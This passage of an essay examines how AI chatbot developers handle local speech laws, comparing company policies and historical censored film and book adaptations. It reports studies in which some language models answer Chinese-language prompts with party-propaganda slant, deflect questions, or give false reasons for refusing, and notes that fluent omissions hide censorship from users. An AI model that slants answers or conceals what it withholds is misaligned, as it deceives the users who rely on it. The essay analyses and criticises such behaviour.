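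The October 2026 revision did not close these gaps. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents a document reorganized around five values, but Mowshowitz found the red-line principles unchanged, so the legal exception and the limit to consumer products remain. He also noticed that OpenAI's explanation of what its strictest rules are for now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of applicable law. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the new edition adds guidance on following social norms, and that OpenAI still says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

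### What other developers publish

Anthropic addresses the problem through its rules for business customers. The constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026 lets a business restrict what Claude discusses, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. This protects people who use Claude through other companies' products, a case that OpenAI's consumer commitments don't cover. It does less to explain refusals, since a user in Bangkok might learn that Claude won't write the flyer without learning that Thai law is the reason. The constitution has no specific rule for omissions that a local law requires. It also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so it might not apply to a specialized version for a government.

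Google and Meta have detailed policies for what other people post or publish, but much less for what their own models write. Google has reported government removal requests since 2010. Meta can block a post in the country where it is illegal and leave it up elsewhere, and it publishes counts of these restrictions. Google's policy guidelines for the Gemini app describe harmful outputs to prevent, such as dangerous instructions, but do not commit Google to telling users when a country's law shapes an answer. Twenty years after Google.cn, Google appears to have promised its chatbot's users less notice of legal restrictions than it gave its search users in China. Meta does not appear to have promised such notice for its assistant either.

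Meta's open-weight models raise a further difficulty because a government can download and retrain them without Meta's help. The license for Llama 4 requires users to obey applicable laws, but not to tell the public which topics they have removed. It also bars people and companies based in the European Union from using the Llama 4 models that process images.

xAI has published system prompts for its chatbot, Grok, since May 2025, after an unauthorized change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Published prompts would expose an instruction such as "do not criticize the king in Thailand", provided that xAI published all of them, but not a restriction that it had trained into the model. In January 2026, after users had made sexualized images of real people with Grok, its sister company X said it would geoblock the creation of images of real people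 in bikinis or underwear wherever they are illegal. That is narrow compliance in its simplest form, and X announced it publicly, though without listing the countries.

### Verdicts on the three requests

A rule about legal restrictions doesn't affect ordinary localization. For example, no law stops a chatbot from giving the user's local emergency number, so the model should give it. OpenAI commits to making safety-critical information easy to get in its consumer products, and the Spec recommends tailoring crisis resources to the user's location.

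The US executive order renaming the Gulf of Mexico does not bind private companies, so an American developer that puts "Gulf of America" first for American users is making its own choice and can't attribute it to the law. Under this position, the model should give both names everywhere. OpenAI's rules would allow the model to vary which name comes first, if that counts as language and not as substance.

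The model should write the flyer in full in Sydney. In Bangkok it should withhold what Section 112 prohibits and tell the user that Thai law is the reason. How much to withhold is hard to say, because the text of the law would allow a flyer about the royal budget, but the authorities have applied it much more broadly. In 2017 a Thai court sentenced the student activist Jatupat Boonpattararaksa to two and a half years in prison after he shared a BBC profile of the king on Facebook. A developer that follows the text will withhold less but may help a user do something that leads to prison, while one that follows the prosecutors' reading will repeat what Google did when it copied the firewall.

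In Bangkok, the safer course is for the model to decline to criticize the king, name Section 112 in the notice, and offer to help with the parts of the protest that don't concern him. The notice matters more here than it did on Google.cn, because the user is the one who could go to prison and may decide to write the flyer without the model. In Sydney, if the user mentions being Thai, the model should add a warning that Section 112 still applies.

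## The case for one standard everywhere, even at the cost of a market

Under narrow compliance, the user in Bangkok gets an honest notice instead of the flyer. People who want a single worldwide standard object that the Thai government still decides the outcome. They ask whether the local law is a legitimate limit on the user's right to speak and to find things out. If it isn't, they think an AI developer should resist it and, in the strictest version of this view, give up the market rather than obey.

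### Article 19 and the three-part test

They rely on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that more than 170 countries have joined. The article protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, regardless of frontiers", which covers reading a chatbot's answer as well as handing out a flyer.

Governments may still restrict speech under Article 19 if the restriction passes the three-part test. The UN Human Rights Committee, the 18 experts who monitor the treaty, explained the test in General Comment 34 (2011).

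A restriction must be set out in law, so a minister's phone call or a secret guideline doesn't count. The law must also be precise enough for people to know in advance what it forbids, and it can't give officials unlimited discretion. Section 112, Thailand's lèse-majesté law, is public and short, but Jatupat, a student, could hardly have predicted from the word "insults" that he would go to prison for sharing a BBC profile of the king.

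The restriction must also serve an aim the treaty permits, which means protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. Sparing a government embarrassment is not one of them. In practice this is the easiest requirement to meet, because a government can describe almost any law as protecting public order. Thailand defends Section 112 as protecting both the king's reputation and national security.

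Finally, the restriction must be necessary and proportionate. The government has to identify a specific threat, show a direct connection between the speech and the threat, and use the least intrusive measure that would work. Section 112 does badly on this test, since its maximum sentence is fifteen years in prison, compared with two for defaming anyone else in Thailand. The Committee wrote in 2011 that insulting a public figure is not enough to justify punishment, and that penalties shouldn't be heavier because of who the target is. In 2017 it urged Thailand to review Section 112.

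Other speech laws easily pass the Article 19 test. A ban on naming a child who has been sexually abused is clear, protects the child, and restricts public debate very little, so a developer that follows Article 19 would withhold the name wherever such a ban applies. "One standard" means applying the same test to every country's laws, which can still lead to different answers in different countries.

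### What the standard asks of a company

The treaty binds governments, not companies. The nearest thing to an agreed standard for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011 but which aren't law. Under Principle 23, companies should obey local law and respect human rights everywhere, and look for ways to honor those rights when the two conflict. According to the official commentary, a company sometimes can't do both, and should then respect rights as far as the circumstances allow and be able to show what it tried. For a chatbot developer, that could mean insisting on a written order, reading it narrowly and challenging it in court.

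The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, has the most practice applying these standards to a company. It adapts a test written for states to Meta's rules, for example by asking whether a user could have understood the rule. In one case it overturned Meta's removal of an Iranian protest slogan against Ali Khamenei, then the country's leader. The slogan literally means "death to Khamenei", but protesters use it to mean "down with Khamenei".

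The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) extends this reasoning to AI developers. The Board considers laws that punish criticism of the authorities incompatible with the treaty, and it worries that models spread the effects of those laws. The models it tested refused 34% of requests for material criticizing governments and leaders in countries that enforce such laws, compared with 14% elsewhere. But the Board doesn't tell companies to leave those countries. It describes geoblocking as a less restrictive way to comply with a bad law, because people elsewhere can still see the content. This position is close to narrow compliance, but the Board also expects companies to have a policy for demands that conflict with human rights, and a company following the Guiding Principles would resist such demands before complying.

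Those who think a company should leave the market go further than the UN or the Board. Their argument is stronger for chatbots than it was for search engines. Google.cn left out other people's web pages, but a chatbot that describes the monuments in Tiananmen Square and omits the massacre misleads the user in its own words. They also expect that complying with demands will invite more, as it may have done for Twitter, and that a reputation for leaving will deter them. Both claims are plausible but hard to test.

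It is hard to decide when to leave a market. The Board cites a UNESCO count of 160 countries where defamation is still a crime. If a developer left every country with a speech law that fails the three-part test, it would lose most of its markets, including several European democracies. The Board faced a similar problem when sorting countries for its study, and looked at whether they enforce their laws against criticism. Under a similar, workable rule, a developer would leave only when a government actually requires it to withhold legitimate political speech and it has run out of ways to resist.

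### Google's exit from Chinese search

Google is the best-known company to have left, though it didn't follow a rule like that one, since it had accepted censorship of Google.cn for four years. On January 12, 2010, it announced that a cyberattack from China had hit it and more than twenty other US companies. While investigating, it found evidence that outsiders had routinely accessed the Gmail accounts of dozens of human rights activists. Google said that the attacks, together with China's blocking of sites such as Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, persuaded it to stop censoring Google.cn.

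On March 22, 2010, Google began redirecting visitors from Google.cn to its Hong Kong site, where it offered uncensored results in the simplified characters that mainland Chinese readers use (Google, 2010). It called the redirect "entirely legal". Chinese officials had made clear that they would not allow an unfiltered search engine on the mainland, and one now accused Google of breaking a written promise. Google kept its researchers and sales staff in China. It also stressed that executives in the United States had made every decision, so that nobody would hold its Chinese employees responsible.

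Like the earlier link to Google.com, the redirect did little for people searching for banned subjects. Users lost more in everyday usefulness than they gained. When the journal Nature surveyed 784 Chinese scientists just before the exit, 84% said losing Google would somewhat or significantly hamper their research. Google's share of Chinese search revenue fell from about a third at the end of 2009 to about a fifth a year later. In 2014 China blocked nearly all Google services, including Gmail.

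Google later tried to return to China. In August 2018 the Intercept revealed Dragonfly, a censored search app that Google had been developing for the country since 2017. The app would have removed sites blocked by China's firewall and blocked searches about subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. A prototype linked searches to the user's phone number. About 1,400 employees signed a letter of protest. That October the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the app could answer well over 99% of queries. Google had made a similar argument to Congress in 2006. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated the project. Google never adopted a public rule against trying again, so it is unclear whether it gave up on principle or because of the protests.

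### Disney's refusal to cut *Lightyear*

Disney faced a smaller version of the choice in 2022 over *Lightyear*, a Pixar film with a brief kiss between two women. Disney had removed the kiss during production and restored it that March, after Pixar employees publicly complained about the company's cuts to gay content. The film did not open in about 14 countries and territories, including Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Malaysia. It did not open in China either. The producer, Galyn Susman, said that China had also asked for cuts and that Disney had refused.

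*Lightyear* earned about $226 million worldwide on a production budget of $200 million, and Deadline estimated Disney's loss at $106 million. The refusal probably explains only a small part of that loss. The film also sold poorly in the United States, where it faced no ban. *Toy Story 4*, from the same series, had earned only about $29 million in Chinese cinemas, and a foreign studio typically keeps a quarter of ticket sales there.

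Disney could hold firm because it was risking only one film at a time, and it kept showing other films in most of those countries. A chatbot developer that refuses to change one kind of answer for a country may lose its whole service there, and users would lose access to it.

### Do users end up with something worse?

The usual objection to leaving is that users end up with domestic services that censor more. Within a year of Google's exit, Baidu had about three quarters of Chinese search revenue. Besides censoring its results, Baidu sold hospitals prominent places in them. In 2016 a student named Wei Zexi died of a rare cancer after paying for an ineffective treatment at a hospital he had found through Baidu. Many Chinese commentators blamed the lack of competition from Google.

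A foreign company that stays in a market won't necessarily censor less than a local one. Microsoft kept its search engine, Bing, running in China. In 2023 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, compared it with Baidu and found that Baidu had more censorship rules, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more results. Google might have done better, since Villeneuve's 2008 comparison found that Baidu censored the most of the four companies he tested.

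With chatbots, the objection now matters less in China than in countries like Thailand. China's users have plenty of domestic chatbots, and neither ChatGPT nor Claude is available there. But if OpenAI left Thailand, a local company could build a replacement on an open-weight model, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek make many of the best ones. Thai developers already use Chinese models. One version of Typhoon 2, the Thai model family with a filter for content about the monarchy, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. Thais could end up with a chatbot that avoids criticizing their king and is also evasive about Tiananmen Square. Running the model locally doesn't fix the evasiveness inherited from the Chinese model, since Lipphardt and colleagues found DeepSeek V3 nearly as evasive on their own machine as online.

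On the other hand, a retrained open-weight model doesn't depend on a company that the government can threaten. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects censored in China. Most people planning a protest in Bangkok couldn't retrain a model themselves, but they could use one hosted abroad until Thailand blocked it.

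A company can also refuse to make cuts and leave the government to decide whether to block the service. Turkey blocked Wikipedia in April 2017 over articles linking the Turkish state to militant groups in Syria. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, refused to remove them and went to court. In December 2019 Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled that the block violated freedom of expression. Turkish readers regained access the next month, after almost three years, with the articles intact. This strategy depends on a court willing to rule against the government, which no company can expect in China.

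### Is the universal standard an American one?

Another complaint is that American companies mistake their own country's rules for universal ones. The US Constitution protects Holocaust denial and most Nazi propaganda, which Germany bans. When Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that Europe had ever more laws "institutionalizing censorship", he was judging European law by an American standard. American rules can also be stricter. In 2016 Facebook deleted a famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, even when Norway's prime minister posted it.

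Human rights law conflicts in places with the American rules on speech. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires countries to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The United States opted out of that article as far as it conflicts with the Constitution. A developer that follows the treaty should therefore accept a German ban on inciting hatred, even though a US court might strike down the same law. Thailand joined the treaty in 1996, so applying Article 19, which protects free expression, in Bangkok holds the Thai government to its own promise. That argument is weaker for China, which signed in 1998 but never ratified, and it doesn't work for Saudi Arabia or the UAE, which never joined.

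The experts don't always agree about what the treaty allows, either. In 1996 the Human Rights Committee upheld France's conviction of Robert Faurisson for denying that the Nazis used gas chambers. In 2011 the Committee wrote that laws punishing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the treaty. A developer deciding whether to follow Germany's ban on Holocaust denial could cite the Committee to support either choice. In practice the developer's lawyers, probably in San Francisco, would decide. Meta lets an outside board overrule it on individual posts, but no AI developer appears to have given an outside body similar power over its model's answers.

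### Apple's Chinese partner

Apple has taken a middle route in China by using a local company's model. China requires anyone offering generative AI to the public to register with its internet regulator, which approved Apple's service in July 2026, according to Quartz (2026). At the end of October, Apple announced that Qwen would work in Siri, Writing Tools and its image-recognition feature, according to TechNode's *Apple confirms Qwen integration for China AI rollout* (2026). Developers began testing on November 4. As of December 2, the public release was still due that month, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026).

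It is less clear who does the censoring. BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* cites an earlier Bloomberg report that Alibaba would "censor and filter AI output" to satisfy the government, while the models that run on the phone would remain Apple's. MacDailyNews says, without giving a source, that phones sold in mainland China download a content filter and keep it when their owners travel abroad.

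Apple may also be more involved than the word "partner" suggests. In August, three unnamed people told Reuters that Apple had trained its own model for China with Alibaba's support, according to AsiaOne's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* (2026). They did not make clear how it would work alongside Qwen, and neither company commented.

The Guiding Principles distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it, and having only a business link to whoever causes it. Even a company with only a link should use its influence over the partner and, if it has none, consider ending the relationship. Suppose Siri passes a question about Tiananmen Square to Qwen, and Qwen deflects it. Alibaba trained the model, but Apple appears to be contributing to the harm because it picked Qwen to meet Beijing's rules and built it into Siri. If Apple had trained the model itself,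 it would be causing the harm. Apple also has little influence over Alibaba, which can't legally drop the censorship.

So the partnership changes who makes the cuts without relieving Apple of much responsibility. It may help users in one respect, because the option to sign in with a Qwen account is at least a hint that the answers come from a Chinese company under Chinese rules.

Google's 2006 argument that a censored service is better than none is weak for Apple, because an iPhone owner in Shanghai can already install Qwen's own app. Having Qwen inside Siri adds convenience but little new information. Apple has more to gain than the owner does, because the missing features had reportedly hurt its sales. Apple also would have given up much less than Google by keeping to one standard, because it could go on selling phones without the AI features, as it had been doing in China for about two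 years.

### Verdicts on the three requests

A uniform standard of accuracy can require different answers in different places. Everyone has the same right to accurate information, so the model should give 112 as the emergency number in Madrid and 911 in Mexico City.

The model should give the same answer about the gulf's name in every country. Article 19 doesn't determine which name comes first. Most countries say "Gulf of Mexico", so the model could reasonably start with that and add that the US government has called it the Gulf of America since 2025. Some Americans will still see that as taking a side. A US law forcing companies to drop the older name would fail the three-part test because it would serve none of the permitted aims.

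The model should write the flyer in both cities and warn the user in Bangkok about Section 112. If the Thai authorities order it to stop, the developer should demand a court order, contest it, and then refuse to comply and let the government block the service. Before refusing, the developer would have to move any employees out of Thailand, where the police could arrest them.

Thailand imposed such a block in April 2007, cutting off YouTube over videos mocking the king. It restored access about five months later, when Google, YouTube's owner, agreed to geoblock videos that broke Thai law. A developer that took the strict position would have to accept a longer block, during which Thais who use the chatbot for homework or medical questions would go without it. A developer that followed only the Guiding Principles could do what Google did, but the user in Bangkok would then get the same refusal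 and notice as under narrow compliance, after a longer dispute.

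## When an adapted version deceives its audience

A company can change its product for a country without telling the audience there, as Warner Bros. did when it brought *Casablanca* to West Germany in 1952. In the 1942 original, Rick, a bar owner in wartime Morocco, has to decide whether to help Victor Laszlo, a resistance leader married to the woman Rick loves, escape from the Germans. NPR's *What's 'Casablanca' Without Nazis?* describes how the studio cut every scene with Nazis and almost every mention of the war, about 25 minutes of film, and covered the gaps with new dialogue. Laszlo became Victor Larsen, a Norwegian atomic physicist who has discovered "delta rays" and is on the run from Interpol. Rick's remark that Laszlo escaped from a concentration camp was changed to say that he broke out of jail.

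The studio wanted to please the public and get approval from the FSK, the German film industry's own ratings board. According to DW's *'Casablanca'* (2022), the studio's German branch made the cuts, apparently to avoid reminding West Germans of their Nazi past. The film did well, but German critics, who had seen only the cut version, gave it lukewarm reviews as a typical Warner Bros. B picture. The full story reached German viewers only in 1975, when the public broadcaster ARD showed a new dub.

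As Davidowicz points out in *‚Hinaussynchronisiert‘*, a study of German dubbing, the 1952 German version of *Casablanca* contained one clue that it had been altered. Its opening credits still named Conrad Veidt, who plays the Nazi Major Strasser, although he no longer appeared in the film. Other dubs contained no such clue. In Alfred Hitchcock's *To Catch a Thief* (1955), Cary Grant's character says that his cook once strangled a German general without a sound. In the German version, he says that she once caught an escaped lion with her bare hands.

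### Spain's dub of *Mogambo*

Under Francisco Franco's dictatorship in Spain, state censors checked every foreign film at least twice, first in the original language and then dubbed. Dubbing let them change a plot as well as cut it. In John Ford's *Mogambo* (1953), Grace Kelly plays a married woman who falls in love with a hunter in Kenya, played by Clark Gable. The Spanish dub removed the adultery by turning her husband into her brother. Miller notes in *Trivia and Other Fun Stuff on MOGAMBO* that the new story implied incest, because the two actors still behaved like a married couple. Spanish audiences laughed at it, according to Azar León (2015) in *El doblaje en el cine estadounidense como herramienta de identidad nacional*.

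*Mogambo* probably deceived fewer people than *Casablanca* because the censors altered it badly. A smaller change in Spain's own dub of *Casablanca* worked better. Rick originally fought against Franco's side in the Spanish Civil War, but in the dub he fought against Germany's annexation of Austria. A Spaniard who didn't know the original had little reason to doubt this.

Spanish censors knew that viewers might notice their changes. *Discursos y prácticas censoras sobre la cinematografía hollywoodiense en la España* (Cánovas Ortega, 2023) examines their files from the 1950s. One censor wanted to cut a shot in *Cat on a Hot Tin Roof* of Elizabeth Taylor in her slip, but let it stay, partly because viewers would have noticed the cut. Studios also helped the censors. When the board banned Hitchcock's *Vertigo*, Paramount offered to add a scene in which a radio announcer reports on the hunt for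 the murderer. The studio said the dubbed announcer could say whatever the censors thought best, for instance that the man was going to the electric chair.

### Hillary Clinton's memoir in China

In 2003 Yilin Press, a government-owned Chinese publisher, published a translation of *Living History*, the memoir of Hillary Clinton, who was then a US senator. It sold 200,000 copies in just over a month. A Yilin official told a Beijing newspaper that the translation kept 99.9% of the original's content. Kahn (2003) reported in the New York Times article *Clinton 'History' Doesn't Repeat Itself in China* that the missing part included most of what Clinton had written about China. The Chinese edition dropped her statement that the killings at Tiananmen had "haunted" her and a paragraph criticizing the authorities for not broadcasting a speech she gave in Beijing.

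Clinton had described Harry Wu as a human rights activist who spent 19 years as a political prisoner in Chinese labor camps. The Chinese edition described him only as a man facing prosecution for espionage. This change did more damage than the cuts, because it made Clinton appear to repeat the Chinese government's charge against a man she had written about with sympathy.

Yilin, the Chinese publisher of Hillary Clinton's *Living History*, didn't mark any of its changes to the book. Customers at a Beijing bookstore were unaware of them, according to CBS News' *China Puts Hillary's Book On Diet*. Clinton's American publisher, Simon & Schuster, posted the missing passages on its website in English and Chinese, with the changes in red, and demanded a recall. Yilin said it had made the changes without consulting the government. It later offered to restore some of the passages but not all, and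 Publishers Weekly's *S&S Nixes Chinese Living History* (2004) reported that Simon & Schuster then ended Yilin's rights to the book.

### The replaced groom in *Together*

In the horror film *Together* (2025), a couple moves to a town where a cult fuses two people into one body. The woman learns from a wedding video that a man they met there was fused with his husband. In the version shown in Chinese cinemas, someone had replaced one groom's face with a woman's, so the video showed a bride and a groom.

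Much of this is well established because anyone can compare the two versions. TheWrap's *Neon Pulls ‘Together’ From Chinese Theaters After Unauthorized Censorship* quotes Neon, the American company that had sold the Chinese rights, as calling the change an "unauthorized edit" by the local distributor, Hishow. Hishow withdrew the film at Neon's request.

The use of AI is an inference. TheWrap presents it as a fact, but Bloomberg's *China Film Edit Alters Gender of Gay Character Via Face Swap* (2025) says only that the edit "likely involved AI", and the statement TheWrap quotes from Neon doesn't mention it. The altered scene doesn't prove how Hishow or its contractors made it, because visual effects studios could replace faces long before generative AI, though it took more time and money.

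The result matters more to the audience than the method. According to Bloomberg, many viewers noticed the change only after people on social media compared the scenes. Earlier edits for Chinese releases had usually removed material. In 2022, for example, Warner Bros. cut two lines alluding to a past romance between two men from a *Fantastic Beasts* film. An attentive viewer may notice a jump where a scene was cut, but a convincing face replacement doesn't leave that clue. If AI did make this change, any distributor will soon be able to afford similar ones.

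### Cards in place of censored scenes

*South Park: The Stick of Truth* (2014), a video game based on the American cartoon, handled censorship in the opposite way. Its publisher, Ubisoft, cut several short scenes from the Australian version and from the European console versions, including one in which aliens probe the characters. In place of each scene, players saw a still picture with a written description of what had been cut. The picture showed a crying koala in the Australian version and a classical statue with its hand over its face in the European ones.

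Players lost the scenes but could hardly mistake the result for the complete game. They knew where each cut was and what it removed, and they could tell the game's makers thought the cuts were ridiculous. In most of Europe they could also buy the PC version, which kept the scenes.

### What makes an adaptation deceptive

All five works kept their original makers' names, but only the game told its audience what was missing.

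| Work | Type of change | Did the audience get a notice? | Could they easily get the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Casablanca*, West Germany, 1952 | Cuts and new dialogue | No | Not in German until 1975 |
| *Mogambo*, Spain | New dialogue | No | Not in Spanish cinemas |
| *Living History*, China, 2003 | Cuts and rewriting | No, and the publisher called it nearly complete | The missing passages were online |
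| *Together*, China, 2025 | A replaced face | No | Not in Chinese cinemas, though clips were online |
| *The Stick of Truth*, Europe and Australia, 2014 | Cuts | Yes, at each cut | On PC in most of Europe |

The notice matters most, because people who know that something is missing, and roughly what, won't draw the wrong conclusion from its absence. But the notice has to reach them with the work. Simon & Schuster's web page was more detailed than Ubisoft's cards, yet it didn't help a reader in a Beijing bookstore who had no reason to look for it.

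Substitution is usually worse than omission, because it gives people a false belief and also hides the fact that something was removed. But omission can create a false belief too. The Chinese edition of *Living History* kept Clinton's account of attending a Protestant service in Beijing but cut her remark that religious freedom was still "a right forbidden to many". Although every remaining word was hers, a reader would probably conclude that she had been pleased by what she saw.

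The author's name matters because it tells people whose views they are getting. If Warner had sold its 1952 film as a new story that reused footage from *Casablanca*, the delta rays would have been silly but not deceptive. The author's consent to changes doesn't prevent the deception. Warner owned *Casablanca* and agreed to its own cuts, but its consent left the German audience no better informed. Qiu Xiaolong, a crime novelist born in Shanghai who writes in English, reluctantly accepted some changes to the Chinese editions of his books, in which Shanghai became "H city". MCLC's *authors compromise to sell in China* reports him saying that publishers made other changes after he had approved what he thought were the final translations. Those later changes wronged Qiu, but his readers were equally unaware of both kinds.

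A change also has to be material, which means it affects something the audience would care about. The share of the text that changed is a poor guide to this. The Japan Times' *Ignorance is no longer bliss for China* (2003) accepted Yilin's figure of 99.9%, because China takes up so little of Clinton's book, but noted that this part would especially interest Chinese readers. According to Davidowicz, the German version of *The Young Lions*, a 1958 war film, lost only about four of its 167 minutes. In one of the two missing scenes, a German captain orders his men to shoot wounded prisoners. In the other, American soldiers find the survivors of a concentration camp.

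Materiality also explains why nobody minds that the Japanese version of *Inside Out* replaced broccoli with green peppers. The film carried no notice of the change and kept its makers' names, but a Japanese child who later learns about it has no reason to feel misled.

Access to the original mainly affects how long a deception lasts. Goethe-Institut's *How Germany became a dubbing nation* says that Germans stopped accepting altered dubs uncritically when DVDs let them hear the original soundtrack. But the DVDs did not always include the full original. The first German version of Hitchcock's *Notorious* turned its Nazis into drug smugglers. In the original, an American agent mentions the chemical company IG Farben. Davidowicz found that this exchange was missing even from German DVDs with the English soundtrack, so viewers who checked that soundtrack would not have heard it either.

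An adapted version deceives people when its makers change something those people care about, keep the original name and don't disclose the change. Substitution makes the deception harder to detect, and it is harder to correct when people can't access the original.

### Doesn't every translation change the original?

Defenders of such versions can reply that no translation leaves a work intact. Dubbed lines have to fit the actors' lips, and many jokes don't survive a literal translation. In the late 1970s, the German scholar Hans Vermeer argued that a translation should serve its purpose for its new audience, even if it then departs from the source. He called this skopos theory, after the Greek word for purpose. For example, the uncut German *Casablanca* of 1975 changed Rick's toast, "Here's looking at you, kid," to "I look into your eyes, little one." The meaning is different, but the line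 became a cult favorite.

Jennifer Kapczynski, a professor of German studies, told NPR that plenty of West Germans were not eager to be confronted with certain aspects of the war. If they wanted a love story without Nazis, Warner's 1952 version served their purpose, and Vermeer's theory might seem to excuse it too. But they could only have chosen that version if they had known there was another. Christiane Nord, a translation scholar who developed Vermeer's theory further, added a duty of loyalty to both the author and the reader. In her view, a translator who departs from what readers expect of a translation should tell them.

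*Ideological Manipulation in the Form of Official Censorship* (2016), a study of Franco's Spain, uses the translation scholar Jorge Díaz-Cintas's distinction between technical manipulation, the changes a medium forces on a translator, and ideological manipulation, deliberate departures from what the original says or shows. The distinction is useful but easy to abuse. Yilin also called its changes to Clinton's book "technical", though its contract with Simon & Schuster allowed only changes that were essential for "a competent and idiomatic translation". Yilin described Harry Wu as an accused spy, which the Chinese language did not require.

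Liu Feng, a senior editor at Yilin, unintentionally gave the best answer to this objection. He said in Publishers Weekly's *Feud over Living History* that the changes were good for "all three sides", meaning Simon & Schuster, Clinton and Yilin, but he didn't mention the readers, whom a translation is supposed to serve.

### A chatbot's answer has no original

People caught these deceptions by comparing two versions. That is much harder with a chatbot, because its answers usually go to one person, and there is no authorized text to check them against and no author who would notice changes to her words.

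An auditor therefore needs a substitute for the original. One option is the same model's answer to the same question in another place or language. Answers vary even when the place and language stay the same, so the auditor has to repeat each question, as Chen and Koudas did. A difference also doesn't show that anybody chose it. For example, the mix-ups between countries that Wang and Suresh found may well be accidental. Another option is to ask the model about a comparable event in a different country and check whether the answer is equally frank. Either way, the auditor has to know the facts, because a model may leave out the same thing everywhere.

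The tests apply to chatbots fairly well once there is something to compare with. An emergency number that differs between Madrid and Mexico City needs no notice, because users want the local number. The order of the two names for the gulf is hardly material if the answer gives both. An open refusal is an omission with a notice, since the user learns nothing about the subject but knows that the model has withheld something. Some models give false reasons for refusing, and those refusals deceive too. A deflection is an omission without a notice, and an answer that presents a government's version as the whole truth is a substitution.

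A fluent answer hides an omission better than a refusal does, and better than most film censors could. The censors had to work with existing footage, so they left clues, such as Conrad Veidt's name in the credits and a brother and sister who acted like a couple. A model writes the whole answer without the missing part, so the paragraphs connect, the tone stays even, and the reply looks complete to the user.

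Whether users notice depends on what they asked for. If a user in Bangkok requests a flyer criticizing the king and gets one about civic participation, she knows immediately that the model hasn't done what she asked. If she instead asks what Thais think of the monarchy and gets three paragraphs about its popularity, she can notice that the critics are missing only if she has already heard of them. Unmarked omissions are therefore most likely to deceive people who know little about a subject, who also have the most reason to ask about it. Like the civil servant in the UAE, the user in Bangkok would check other sources only if she suspected something. She may also trust the answer because of the chatbot's brand, especially if she has found the same chatbot reliable elsewhere.

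The notice OpenAI has promised would deal with most of this, but it couldn't be as informative as Ubisoft's cards. The cards worked because a written description of a scene is milder than the scene. A chatbot's forbidden answer is usually text already, so a full description of an insult to the king would repeat the insult.

### The same subjects in English and Chinese

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, March 2026) compared English and Chinese answers from nine small open-weight models, eight of them Chinese. The results give some idea of how often models refuse openly and how often they answer with a slant. Frank wrote 32 English prompts about subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, ranging in tone from neutral to provocative. Each had a counterpart about another country, such as the 1970 shooting of students at Kent State University in Ohio for the Tiananmen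 massacre. He also used 16 Chinese prompts, all in the two harsher tones.

GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 English prompts, giving detailed and accurate accounts even when the question about Tiananmen was provocative. In Chinese, it refused three or four of the 16 prompts (Frank gives both figures), on Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. The harsher average tone of the Chinese prompts can't explain the difference, because half of the English prompts used the same two tones as the Chinese ones and GLM-Z1 answered them all.

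This resembles the Chinese *Living History*, because people who read English could get the full text. But users could at least see GLM-Z1's refusals, and its other Chinese answers may have misled people more. Frank had another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the answers from 1 for neutral to 5 for party propaganda. Excluding refusals, GLM-Z1's Chinese answers averaged 3.75. All nine models scored about 1 on the questions about other countries.

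Alibaba's newest models refused the fewest prompts and gave the most slanted answers. Qwen2.5-7B, from September 2024, refused one of the 16 Chinese prompts, and Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused four. The two Qwen3.5 models that Frank tested, from February 2026, refused none, although the scoring model counted two short stock statements from the larger one as refusals. Over the same period, the average slant score rose from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to the maximum of 5.

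Human readers confirmed part of this for older models. Two people each classified 128 Chinese answers from four models, half of them from a control run that repeated the same prompts. They found party propaganda in 94% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 78% of those from a small version of DeepSeek-R1. They found none in those from GLM-4, another Zhipu model, which was accurate 88% of the time and openly refused most of the rest, so Chinese models don't all behave alike. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the one American model, evaded the question in 59% of its answers, which shows that models from outside China can also evade questions in Chinese. The two readers agreed well about propaganda but much less about evasion, which is harder to define.

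The evidence for GLM-Z1's refusals is stronger than the evidence for Qwen's perfect score. Refusals are easy to recognize, and the two readers agreed on every one they classified. The scores come from a single AI judge, which tends to detect politics where people don't. In a separate check, it labeled 43 answers as evasive, and a human reader agreed on only 14. Sixteen prompts is also a small sample. When Frank screened a larger group of models with eight prompts each, Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, appeared to censor Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more than comparable foreign ones. With 32 prompts, the gap shrank to 9 points.

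If the Qwen trend is real, Alibaba's models have become more deceptive while appearing more open. Qwen3-8B might have refused to answer a student in Chengdu who asked about Tiananmen, and she might have wondered why. Qwen3.5 would give her a misleading answer instead, and an auditor who counted only refusals would record an improvement.

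## When obeying local rules becomes political censorship

Telling users that a product is restricted can keep it from deceiving them, but it doesn't make the restriction fair. A chatbot could tell every user in Bangkok what kind of criticism of the king it had left out, and it would still be helping the Thai government suppress that criticism. A company therefore has to judge the rule as well as how it complies.

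The term "political censorship" fits best when a government restricts speech to protect itself or its allies from criticism or organized opposition. Not every rule that restricts speech about politics does this. Governments seldom admit to this motive, but the three-part test can help detect it. If a rule is vague, serves no permitted aim or goes much further than its aim requires, it may well have another purpose. But some rules that fail the test are only clumsy. Germany's treatment of Nazi symbols in video games was an example for about twenty years.

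### Swastikas in German games

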